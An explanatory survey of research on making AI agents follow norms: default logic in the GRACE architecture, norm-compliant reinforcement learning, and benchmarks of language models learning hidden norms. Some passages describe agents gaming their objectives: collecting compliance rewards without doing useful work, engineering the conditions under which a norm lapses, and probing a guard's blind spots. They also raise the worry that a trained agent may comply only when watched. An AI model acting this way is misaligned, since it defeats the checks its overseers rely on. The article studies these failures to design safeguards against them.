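Let $W$ be the known facts, including the fact that the robot can't both rescue and avoid pushing, and let $D$ be the set of all defaults. The robot has to choose a subset $S$ of $D$ to accept, which Horty calls a scenario. $\text{Prem}(\delta)$ is the "if" part of a default, $\text{Conc}(\delta)$ is its conclusion, $\text{Conc}(S)$ is the set of conclusions of the defaults in $S$, and $\vdash$ means "logically implies". Three definitions then sort the defaults:

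$$\text{Triggered}(S) = \{\delta \in D : W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \text{Prem}(\delta)\}$$

$$\text{Conflicted}(S) = \{\delta \in D : W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)\}$$

$$\text{Defeated}(S) = \{\delta \in D : \text{some } \delta' \in \text{Triggered}(S) \text{ has } \delta' > \delta \text{ and } W \cup \{\text{Conc}(\delta')\} \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)\}$$

A default is triggered if its condition holds, conflicted if what the robot has accepted rules out its conclusion, and defeated if a higher-ranked triggered default rules out its conclusion. A default is *binding* if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding once the robot accepts it.

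With two defaults there are four scenarios to check:

| Defaults the robot accepts | Binding, with no ranking | Binding, if $\delta_1 > \delta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | Rescue |
| Rescue | **Rescue** | **Rescue** |
| Don't push | **Don't push** | None |
| Both | None | None |

The entries in bold match the first column, so those scenarios are proper. Without a ranking, the robot can consistently accept either duty. If rescuing ranks higher, rescuing is the only proper scenario. The robot has then chosen a consistent subset of the norms that apply, a step for which Arnold and Scheutz gave no procedure.

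GRACE uses a fixed ranking of defaults, so the same default wins every time two conflict. Horty also describes theories in which further reasons determine the ranking, so it can change with the circumstances. A fixed ranking is simpler to learn, but it can't directly represent that danger outranks privacy only when the danger is serious.

### One correction in a therapy session

Jahn and colleagues illustrate learning with an imaginary therapy assistant built on a language model. They say they chose the example to explain the design and don't mean to endorse the hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. The assistant starts with two defaults, in which $X$ stands for whatever piece of information or wish is involved:

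$$\delta_1:\ \text{private}(X) \Rightarrow \text{protect}(X)$$

$$\delta_2:\ \text{wish}(X) \Rightarrow \text{follow}(X), \qquad \delta_2 > \delta_1$$

The ranking would, for example, let patients have their own details passed on if they want that.

A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The moral module classifies his location as private, which triggers $\delta_1$. He hasn't expressed a wish, so $\delta_2$ isn't triggered, and the only permitted type of action is to protect the location. Calling the emergency services would disclose where he is, so the decision module finds nothing useful that it may do and does nothing. The guard checks that doing nothing discloses no private data, and allows it.

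The adviser sees this and objects. The objection has a fixed form with three parts, which are the action taken, the type of action the adviser expected, and the reason:

$$(\text{do nothing},\ \text{report}(X),\ \text{foreseeable harm}(X))$$

The moral module first works out which part of the system was at fault. If reporting had been the only permitted type and the assistant had still done nothing, the decision module and the guard would have been to blame. But reporting wasn't on the list, so the rules themselves need to change. The moral module finds no rule about foreseeable harm and adds one:

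$$\delta_3:\ \text{foreseeable harm}(X) \Rightarrow \text{report}(X), \qquad \delta_3 > \delta_1$$

The new rule ranks above $\delta_1$ because $\delta_1$ was triggered in the case the adviser criticised. It is not ranked against $\delta_2$, which played no part in that case.

| Patient's message | Duties before the correction | Duties after it |
|---|---|---|
| He will hurt himself in the park | Protect his location | Report the risk |
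| The same, but he asks the assistant not to intervene | Protect his location and follow his wish | Report the risk *or* follow his wish |

If another patient sends the first message, the assistant will call for help. The adviser needed only one case and one sentence to correct it, with no retraining. Anyone can read the new rule and dispute it. An agent that learned from rewards would have received only a low score for doing nothing, and would have needed many such scores to work out what it should have done and why.

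However, a system that learns new duties from its violations has to commit each violation once, and the correction comes too late for the first patient affected. In a clinic, its designers would therefore have to write most of the important rules beforehand or train it on simulated cases.

How widely the correction applies also depends on how the adviser words the reason. "Foreseeable harm" covers a threat of suicide, but it also covers a patient who plans to go running on an injured knee, so after the correction the assistant would have to report him too. The adviser could object again and name a narrower reason, but the moral module never searches for one itself, as the ownership robot by Tan and colleagues does. If the adviser words a reason too narrowly, the assistant won't recognise it in the next case. For example, explaining silence in a library by saying "this is a library" teaches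 the machine less than saying "people are reading".

### Ties and contradictory advice

The second message produces a tie, because nothing ranks the patient's wish against the duty to report. In Horty's terms, there are two proper scenarios. He considers saying that an agent ought to do whatever at least one proper scenario supports, or only what all of them support. GRACE instead treats the two duties as options and leaves the choice to the decision module, which may estimate how likely the patient is to hurt himself, whether help would arrive in time, and what best serves its own goal. In the example, the module decides to call for help.

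This brings back some of the flattening that GRACE was meant to remove. The hardest moral question in the example, whether to override a suicidal patient's wish, is left to the opaque part of the system. Dargasz's robot chooses at random between proper scenarios so that a tie doesn't stop it from acting, and a random choice at least doesn't favour whatever suits the robot's job. The tie in the GRACE example may also last. If the assistant happens to choose as the adviser would have, the adviser won't object, so no ranking is recorded and the assistant may choose differently next time.

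Oddly, the logic also lets a triggered default defeat a lower-ranked one even if the agent doesn't act on the higher one. So if the assistant follows the wish and doesn't report, the duty to report still cancels the duty to protect the patient's location. By the published definitions, the assistant could then tell the patient's employer where he is, as long as this didn't count as intervening.

The guard has a related problem when duties are compatible. As Jahn and colleagues define it, the guard accepts an action that fits at least one permitted type. This is correct for alternatives such as reporting and not intervening. But suppose a patient gives his address and asks not to talk about his family. Both duties hold, yet the guard would accept a reply that avoids the family and discloses the address, because it fits one permitted type. Dargasz's version handles this correctly for prohibitions,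 because the robot commits to one proper scenario and may take only actions that satisfy every prohibition in it. Both problems look like slips that a more careful definition could fix.

Contradictory advice is a deeper problem. Suppose a second adviser objects to the emergency call, saying that the assistant should have protected the location because it was private. The update in Dargasz's algorithm adds rankings but never withdraws one, so the assistant would now rank reporting above privacy and privacy above reporting. Each default then defeats the other, and the only proper scenario is the empty one. The assistant is left with neither duty, even though each adviser wanted it to follow one of them.

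*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the design, acknowledges that people may give inconsistent feedback and leaves the problem to future research. Olson and Forbus's learner is designed for teachers who disagree, and it weighs what they say. GRACE assumes a single authority with the final say, which may be a user, a committee of experts or a document that the public helped to write. A committee has to settle its internal disagreements before it gives the machine feedback.

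That authority also determines how good the machine's morals are, as Jahn and colleagues acknowledge. Dargasz describes a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to save another because it has learned to rank rescue above not pushing. Dargasz writes that the robot is "arguably" reasoning soundly, but many people would disagree, since the person it pushes may drown too. The robot can give its reason and show the ranking behind it, but the ranking came from the adviser. Olson's argument from luck also applies here, and GRACE has no axioms that advice can't override.

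### The robot on the bridge

Dargasz built a working version of the bridge world for the thesis. The robot has to carry a package from the north shore to the south while simulated people walk about and sometimes fall into the river. It begins with no moral rules at all. At each step it does the following:

1. The simulation supplies the state of the world and labels for the morally relevant facts, such as "person in the water".
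2. The robot works out which duties it can't fulfil together, finds the proper scenarios and picks one.
3. If the scenario contains a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that task takes over.
4. Otherwise the robot continues with its delivery behind a shield, a filter that removes every action that would violate a prohibition.
5. If the judge (the thesis's name for the adviser) objects, the robot adds the judge's reason as a default and ranks it above the defaults it had accepted.

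The robot treats duties and prohibitions differently because a filter can't enforce every duty. A filter can enforce a prohibition by blocking the action that would break it. But suppose the person in the water can't climb out and isn't in danger of drowning. The robot ought to pull them out eventually, but there is no particular moment at which it has violated that duty, because it could still pull them out later. Computer scientists call the prohibition a safety property and this kind of duty a liveness property. To satisfy a liveness property, the robot needs something that makes it pursue the goal, which is why Dargasz gives rescues their own network.

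A drawback of this division is that, as Dargasz's algorithm is written, the shield operates only when no rescue is under way. During a rescue, only the rescue network's own training would keep the robot from knocking someone off the bridge on its way to the swimmer, even if it could get there without pushing anyone.

Dargasz reports that in the first tests the robot learned its reasons from the judge's corrections and acted on the duties it inferred from them. Dargasz also compares the robot with one trained by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives moral and practical goals separate rewards, and sees further support for the approach in the comparison. The tests exposed limitations in the architecture and flaws in the program, and Dargasz calls the results "promising", which seems fair for a first prototype. The framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, as the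 thesis discusses. The robot follows the same ranking whether the swimmer will certainly drown or would probably reach the shore, unless someone supplies a separate label for each case.

The judge in these experiments was another rule-based program. *Acting for the Right Reasons* had proposed this design to keep the feedback consistent. The experiments therefore showed that the robot could learn from a judge that never errs, never contradicts itself and always names the reason in the robot's own vocabulary. But whoever wrote the judge's rules could have given them to the robot directly. The method becomes useful when the judge knows the right answer in each case but couldn't have written the rules in advance, and the experiments didn't include such a judge.

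In January 2026 Dargasz released two programs that apply GRACE, one to reinforcement learning and one to language models. The first appears to continue the thesis prototype, since it has the same name. Jahn and colleagues write that the programs show that the approach is feasible and can guide behaviour by reasons in both settings, but their paper reports no measurements from either program. The therapy session is an example worked out on paper rather than recorded from a running system.

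Jahn and colleagues are building a full version as open-source software and list what they still have to evaluate:

- how much the moral module and the guard slow the agent down or hurt its performance;
- how reliably the agent keeps to its norms, including in situations that it hasn't met before;
- whether the system can use advice from real human overseers;
- how good its justifications are.

These include most of the advantages the paper claims over a single policy. For now, the case for GRACE therefore rests on its design and a small simulated world.

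### What counts as respecting privacy

The logic of defaults operates on statements such as "this is private" and "this would protect the location", and something else has to establish whether they are true. In the bridge world, the simulation labels the facts. In the therapy example, the moral module simply infers that the park is private information and that the harm is foreseeable. A real assistant would have to recognise that a patient who writes "you won't hear from me again" may be in danger, or may only be cancelling his subscription. A learned classifier would probably do this, but the logic, like the rules for the broken traffic light, cannot represent the classifier's uncertainty.

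The same difficulty returns when the guard checks an action. In the paper's example, the decision module proposes to dial a number, and the guard would need only a list of numbers to reject the call if it isn't to an emergency service. But if the patient's sister asks where he is, the assistant might propose to answer that it can't say, but that the weather is lovely for a walk in the park. Whether this protects his location depends on what she will infer from it. Jahn and colleagues call such decisions "non-trivial" and allow the guard to combine a formal core with neural components that interpret what it observes. They suggest writing the types of action in temporal logic, the notation that Kasenberg and colleagues used for the consent norm, but have yet to work this out.

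A designer can write the test by hand or train a classifier to perform it. A hand-written test will miss the remark about the weather. A classifier may catch it, but the meaning of "respecting privacy" then comes from a learned model, and people can't inspect or contest it in the way GRACE was meant to allow. They can still see that the assistant followed the rule about privacy, which narrows down where it went wrong. Kwon and colleagues' hybrid has the same limitation.

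Members of the group have since argued that the guard must not be entirely a learned model. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) contend that training an agent with rewards for observed behaviour can prove only that it complies when someone might notice a violation, not that it complies unconditionally. They take no position on which kind of agent such training tends to produce. A guard that blocks the forbidden action works with either kind of agent, provided it recognises the action.

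For the same reason, they want the guard's core to be explicit rules that people can verify, with learned components only where the system interprets the world or matches an action to a type. They concede that these interfaces remain open to attack, but they think the risk is smaller there. A classifier trained only to classify whether actions fit a description has no other task that errors would help it complete, so its mistakes should be ordinary and undirected.

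The agent can still exploit the guard's undirected mistakes, because the decision module looks for the most useful action that the guard will accept. If the guard wrongly accepts one harmful action in a thousand, and some of those actions serve the agent's goal especially well, the agent will choose them more often than chance, without any intent to deceive. Baum and colleagues expect agents to probe the guard's blind spots, but answer that people can at least study the problem with formal tools because the guard's standard is explicit.

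They also exclude from this treatment norms such as those against manipulation and misleading framing, which have to be judged case by case and which no list of forbidden actions captures. For these they rely on human oversight and, perhaps, something like a good disposition in the agent itself. Many everyday norms are like this, including most of what Arnold and Scheutz meant by the spirit of a norm. A guard can reliably stop an assistant from dialling the wrong number, but it would need a great deal of common sense to detect that a polite reply was meant to humiliate someone.

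## Training reinforcement learners to obey explicit norms

GRACE keeps norms in a separate moral module, but other researchers train them into the agent's behaviour. People write the norms in a formal language, and the agent learns by trial and error, or calculates in advance, how to do its job without breaking them. These systems mostly do not discover norms themselves. The main exception is a simulated supermarket shopper that learns its norms from demonstrations.

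### Putting a price on each norm

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) gave a simulated vacuum robot four norms to follow while a person wandered between two rooms making messes. Each norm was a temporal-logic formula weighted by its importance.

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
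| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In simplified form, the second norm is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\neg\,\text{robot talks})\ \mathbf{U}\ (\neg\,\text{person talking})\big).$$

As in the consent norm, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until", so at every moment the robot must stay silent until the person is not talking. If the person is already silent, the robot may speak immediately.

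The robot's world is modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Software converts each formula into an automaton, a small set of linked stages that tracks whether the robot is following the norm. The planner then combines the state of the world with the current stage of every automaton, which provides the memory that the learner in the consent experiment lacked.

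No plan can satisfy the first norm completely, because the person keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge. So at each step the robot may suspend any norm $i$ at a cost equal to its weight $w_i$. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected total:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i\ \text{suspended at}\ t} w_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so later violations count slightly less.

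In one scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps. Waiting incurs a total penalty of $1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97$ and vacuuming incurs a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass will injure the person if they walk in, and the probability that they do is 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least $1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.125 = 5{,}001$, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage to itself.

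In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and will probably still be talking when it arrives. The penalty for interrupting is about 4, and the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The total of 104 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

That decision depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz needed discounting to keep the totals finite, and they admit that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

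The robot doesn't learn anything, although they call the approach hybrid. It plans with complete knowledge of how its world works, using norms and weights that people supply. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. The same researchers developed two methods for the reverse problem of inferring norms from behaviour. One finds the weights that best explain what a norm-following teacher does, and the other also looks for a small set of norms to go with those weights. Scheutz later wrote that these methods were feasible only in small domains.

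### Taking the limits from demonstrations

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use a much simpler way to extract norms. Their learner watches agents that it assumes obey all the norms, and applies three rules to each state:

- If every demonstrator took the same action, that action is obligatory.
- If they took different actions, all of those actions are permitted.
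- Any action that nobody took is forbidden.

The learner then practises its task by ordinary reinforcement learning, but chooses only among the permitted actions. Where an action is obligatory, the learner has nothing to learn because it has no other option.

The test environment is a simulated supermarket where software checks for 12 kinds of norm violation, including shoplifting, blocking the exit and putting food back on the wrong shelf. In the first task, the agent had to fetch a basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions that mattered. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed around 1,500 attempts to perform well. Scheutz and Little report that their learner never violated a norm. In a longer shopping task, an ordinary learner could commit more than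 50 violations per attempt early in training.

This comparison leaves out the 2,500 attempts Scheutz and Little used to train the demonstrator, an ordinary reinforcement learner that was penalised for violations and then produced the demonstrations. The new learner is fast largely because it copies this demonstrator, and Scheutz and Little have not yet compared it with a program that only copies.

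It is also doubtful that the learner's "obligations" are norms. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action may look obligatory only because it is the best one. Most of the 278 obligations probably just describe a short route to the baskets. Arnold and Scheutz had criticised inverse reinforcement learning for the same confusion between what people must do and what brings reward.

A second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It compares two shopping trips with different lists, finds the places that both shoppers visited, and records what changed from each of these places to the next. From this it infers that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay, and leave. Paying is a norm, but taking a basket is usually just convenient, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two.

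The method also assumes that every action succeeds. If one fails, the shopper could end up somewhere no demonstrator had been, where every action counts as forbidden. Scheutz and Little suggest that it could then consult a common-sense database or a large pretrained model to judge whether it is breaking a norm and work out how to get back.

### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

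When people write the norms themselves, they still have to decide how to train a learner to follow them. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, proposed a method named after a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient. An authority writes specifications in temporal logic, and the agent earns an extra reward when it satisfies them. The authority can describe the world in different terms from those the agent uses for its task.

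Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, showed that rewarding an agent for complying with a norm can go wrong. In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it sells at a market. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the merchant gets a reward $r$ at every step at which it complies. But it also complies when no tree is nearby, so it can collect rewards without doing anything useful.

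With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying the norm yields a higher return than cutting the tree only if $r$ is above about 103. But once $r$ exceeds 60, the merchant gets a higher return by staying in a dangerous area, making futile attempts to escape and collecting $r$ each time. So no value of $r$ makes the merchant both obey the norm and finish the journey.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the scheme and described violations instead. For the ban on cutting wood, the formula is

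$$\Diamond(\text{at tree} \wedge \text{cut wood}),$$

where $\Diamond$ means "at some point". The agent pays a penalty when the formula becomes true, and earns nothing merely because a norm isn't in force. The automaton then resets, so the agent also pays for the next violation. To allow an exception, the designer adds a bonus that cancels the penalty.

### Duties that follow a violation

Some norms apply only after someone has broken another norm. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. In AIhub's driving example, cars should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the car behind gets closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

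Ordinary rewards work badly for such duties. Suppose a designer joins the two driving norms into one formula and rewards the agent for satisfying it. Once the car behind is too close, the formula is false whatever the agent does, so slowing down earns no reward. A separate bonus for slowing down could be worse, because the agent might let cars get too close to collect the bonus.

Separate penalties avoid both problems. In one test by Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area, and another 120 if bandits attack it there and it doesn't hand over its goods. Resisting brings the total penalty to 125, so the merchant still has a reason to obey the second duty after breaking the first. The researchers forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more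 resources. Without the reset, it would have ignored the prohibition at the second area, because after the first violation it would have been penalized on either route.

### Ranking norms and computing the penalties

The researchers chose the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. In 2025 they introduced Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts, which compute the penalties from a ranking of the norms. AIhub reports that this work won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a major AI conference.

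The method treats each norm as a separate objective. The agent learns one estimate, $Q_0(s,a)$, of the reward it can expect from its job after action $a$ in state $s$. For each norm $i$ it learns another, $Q_i(s,a)$, which is minus the expected number of future violations, with later ones discounted. It then chooses the action with the highest

$$Q_0(s,a) + \sum_i p_i\,Q_i(s,a),$$

where $p_i$ is the penalty for breaking norm $i$.

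The designer strictly ranks the norms by importance instead of setting the penalties. The method keeps the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then among these the ones with the fewest expected violations of the second norm, and so on. The agent's own reward comes last. To find the penalties, an algorithm first computes the policies that would be best under some choice of penalties and picks the one that respects the ranking. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then finds the smallest penalties that make this policy score higher than all the others.

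The following illustration uses invented numbers. A hospital robot must deliver medicine by noon (the higher-ranked norm) and keep out of a quiet ward (the lower-ranked one). It has three options:

| Option | Late deliveries | Trips through the ward | Reward | Score with penalties 12 and 21 | Score with penalties 40 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 1 | 0 | 20 | 8 | −20 |
| Cross the ward once | 0 | 1 | 30 | **9** | 20 |
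| Cross twice, to fetch another parcel | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 | **30** |

The ranking rules out going around, because the medicine would be late, and places one crossing above two. For the robot to choose one crossing, the ward penalty $p_2$ must exceed 20, so that $30 - p_2 > 50 - 2p_2$, and the lateness penalty $p_1$ must exceed $p_2 - 10$, so that $30 - p_2 > 20 - p_1$. The smallest whole numbers that work are 21 for the ward and 12 for lateness. A designer who guessed 40 for lateness, the more important norm, and 10 for the ward would get a robot that crosses the ward twice.

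The more important norm ends up with the smaller penalty because being late already reduces the robot's reward. The same thing happened in the researchers' main test, where the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The algorithm set penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the size of a penalty does not indicate the priority of its norm.

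The only way to the market led through a dangerous area. With the prohibition alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms and the ranking, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second. In the test with bandits, the algorithm found that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough to produce the intended behaviour.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan prove that if the norms never conflict, some policy minimises the expected violations of all of them at once. If they do conflict, there is still always a policy that satisfies the ranking, and any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties satisfies it. These guarantees apply to optimal policies, which a learner may not reach in limited training. They also don't prevent violations during training, and they depend on correct labels for facts such as "in a dangerous area".

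Computing the penalties for the two norms in the sunset test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even on a small grid.

### When the norms change

Because the agent keeps a separate estimate for each norm, a designer can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero, and restore it later. The designer may have to rerun the linear program to adjust the other penalties, but doesn't have to repeat the compute-intensive step before it.

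The researchers tested this by banning a merchant from cutting wood but, after 15 steps, permitting it to cut wood when it carried none. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second once the permission was in force, and then obeyed the ban again. But the designers had already included this permission in the set-up. The agent has no estimate for a norm that nobody anticipated and would have to train again.

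Switching off a norm may also produce poor behaviour for a while. The agent makes its estimates as if it will keep acting as it did in training, when the norm was in force. A merchant trained to avoid trees may therefore underestimate what it could earn from them after the ban ends. The published guarantees cover only a fixed set of norms.

When norms change, Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot has to compute a new plan, which is practical only with a handful of norms. Scheutz and Little's shopper can add permissions as it sees more demonstrations, and needs to practise again only where the new permissions apply. But its algorithm never withdraws a permission, so if the supermarket bans a route that earlier customers used, the shopper will still treat it as allowed, however many people it then sees avoiding it.

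### Neural networks and looser rankings

The merchant stores its estimates in tables, which would be far too large for a complicated world. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, used neural networks instead and tested them in the video game Pac-Man. They could no longer compute the penalties exactly, so they tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and kept the best.

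The researchers also dropped the strict ranking of norms. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose top norm is avoiding collisions would stay in the garage, because it could crash on any journey. Their replacement still gives higher-ranked norms more weight, but allows slightly more violations of a high-ranked norm if this prevents many violations of a lower one. The designer sets this trade-off with a single number. Raising the number to make the ranking stricter slightly improved compliance with the higher norm and sharply reduced compliance with the lower one.

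One norm, "vegan", forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts. Pac-Man ate between three and four ghosts per game without norms and fewer than 0.01 with this one, but its score fell by more than 40% because eating ghosts earns points.

Norms were harder to obey when they conflicted. A higher-ranked norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, broke this norm in about 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one required. The researchers had tuned the penalties using PPO. With the same penalties, DQN, another standard algorithm, broke the higher norm in 41% of games and won only 18% of all games, so penalties that work for one algorithm may fail for another.

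Pac-Man also learned a duty to give up a turn after violating the rule against eating ghosts. When trained with PPO, it failed to do so about three times in 1,000 games.

In these tests, the game supplied a list of relevant facts. When DQN learned from screen images instead, it still obeyed the vegan norm, but the researchers could not train it to perform well when that norm conflicted with the duty to eat a ghost. They think the penalty for missing the deadline came too late for the network to connect it to earlier choices. Even with images, the game identified which norms Pac-Man had broken. A real robot would have to detect violations itself, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that mistakes would lead to missed or undeserved punishments.

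### The Pinocchio pipeline

None of these systems lets people disagree about whether a norm applies. Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, adds a stage for such disagreements. The learner does whatever earns a reward, like Pinocchio, and a group of software advisers serves as its conscience, like Jiminy Cricket. The advisers represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police.

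For each norm, the advisers put forward arguments about the current situation. One argument may give a reason the norm doesn't apply, and another may defeat that reason and restore the norm. A symbolic reasoner determines which arguments stand. If it finds that the agent broke a norm that was in force, the system converts this result into a number the agent can learn from. The learning method builds on Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which treats avoiding violations as a separate objective. Alcaraz wants compliance to take priority over the task. He objects to an earlier framework he helped design because it let an agent trade ethical judgements against task rewards.

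The norms come from outside the pipeline. Alcaraz reviews methods for identifying them and leaves users to choose one. A new algorithm, ARIA, then learns the exceptions to these norms from behavioural data and presents them as a graph of arguments that people can read. This would spare designers from listing every exception by hand, which Arnold and Scheutz's clause about "normal" contexts would otherwise require.

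Alcaraz tests the parts separately. A simulated taxi has to learn its job while obeying norms against speeding and against stopping on the road. Alcaraz tests ARIA by measuring its accuracy on standard classification datasets and examining its explanations. Good accuracy on such data would not show that ARIA can find the exceptions people make in a real community.

Exceptions also create a new way to cheat: an agent may bring about the conditions under which a norm lapses, just to escape the norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. For example, the merchant that is permitted to cut wood when it carries none could dump its wood and cut more, since it earns points for gathering. The simulation discourages this with a penalty for unloading outside the market.

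Alcaraz doubts that designers can prevent norm avoidance by writing norms more carefully, since programmers have often overlooked conceptual flaws. The thesis instead proposes ways to discourage avoidance during training and compares them in small simulated worlds. These methods must not block every action that makes a norm lapse, because many are legitimate, such as buying a ticket before parking.

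## How well language models learn and apply norms without a separate reasoner

The Pac-Man learner and Alcaraz's taxi need people to write their norms in a formal language and a simulation to supply the relevant facts. A language model needs neither. If a librarian tells it that the reading room is for quiet work, it will usually work out that this rules out phone calls but not a fire alarm. If language models can do this reliably, a separate reasoner would only add work and new sources of error.

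### The case for leaving the reasoner out

Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, argue that symbolic reasoning confines agents to the environments their designers modelled, while people think and talk about norms in ordinary language. In their hypothetical example, a robot called Rosie is looking after a child under three who asks for a large pair of scissors. Rosie has some general norms and queries a language model trained on childcare scenarios about whether fetching the scissors would violate any. Without anyone having written a rule about scissors, the model identifies two violations and suggests asking the child's mother about safety scissors instead. Rosie then stores what it has learned for next time.

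Some later evidence supports this view. GPT-4 alone matched people's yes-or-no verdicts on exceptions about as well as Kwon and colleagues' hybrids did. A reasoner also leaves out whatever its variables can't represent, such as whether the child in the snack queue crushed her own cookies.

Developers can also train a model on written principles. In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, then learns from its own comparisons of answers. In deliberative training, which OpenAI described in 2024, a model learns the text of its rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. Both methods give the model explicit norms, and the text can explain what a norm is for, which none of Arnold and Scheutz's four steps does. But the network that learned the principles also interprets them, so there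 is no separate reasoner. Baum and colleagues' objection that training on observed behaviour can't prove unconditional compliance applies here too.

If a model trained in this way still behaves badly, more training may fix the problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that language models understand morality far better than they act on it, and call this gap a "capability overhang". Checking an answer is easier than producing a good one, so developers could use the model's understanding to train its behavior.

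The same survey gives reason for caution about how much models understand. Of the 69 evaluations of moral competence that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 66 used fixed test cases, and almost all presented the morally relevant facts already picked out. A robot in a café has to find those facts in a raw stream of information and recognize when it needs to know more, but only one evaluation tested the first ability and three tested the second.

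Training on written principles also requires someone to write them first. Wynn and colleagues object that constitutional training aims at a fixed target, while norms keep changing. Savarimuthu and colleagues see the same limit in fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), which leaves a model with a static set of norms. They suggest that an agent keep newly discovered norms in a memory, which still requires a way to discover them.

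### A hidden norm in a café

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether a model can learn and apply norms. Six to ten simulated agents move around a grid laid out as a café. The model under test controls one of them, the newcomer, and path-planning programs control the others. Each agent has two errands to complete in order, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. At each step it can move one square or wait. Agents wear orange, green or blue shirts, which mark three social groups.

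One norm governs the café, and nobody tells the newcomer what it is. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step, and everyone can see it. The newcomer earns 10 points for each errand and loses 20 for each violation, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole task. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training text.

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
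|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter zigzags |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

Each norm also has an exact definition. If $x'$ is the square an agent moves to, $D$ the set of doors and $d_A$ the left door, the norm that everyone must leave by the left door is

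$$x' \in D \Rightarrow x' = d_A.$$

The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step, the model receives a picture of the café and a description of where everyone is. It chooses an action, then writes down its current belief about the norm and how confident it is. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the model has some sanctions to observe. The researchers freeze the model's belief at the end of the phase.

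They then test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library, with up to 100 steps in each. They arrange every episode so that the shortest route violates the norm. If the norm forbids the bottom door, for instance, the newcomer's first errand is to sit near that door, and an agent that doesn't know the norm will leave through it. An episode is a joint success if the newcomer completes both errands without a single violation:

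$$\text{joint success} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both errands are complete and } \sum_t \omega_t = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\omega_t$ is 1 if the newcomer violates the norm at step $t$. A newcomer therefore can't score by standing still.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
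| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Best reinforcement learner | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The stronger models did only slightly worse in a new place, which suggests that they had learned something general about the norm and not just a route through the café. The reinforcement learner, which trained on each norm for a million steps, mostly failed outside the café.

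GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 56% of the café episodes when the researchers didn't tell it the norm and in 9.3% when they did, so not knowing the norm seems to explain about five-sixths of its failures. Poor navigation can't explain much of Opus 5's failure, since it completed 95.7% of its errands.

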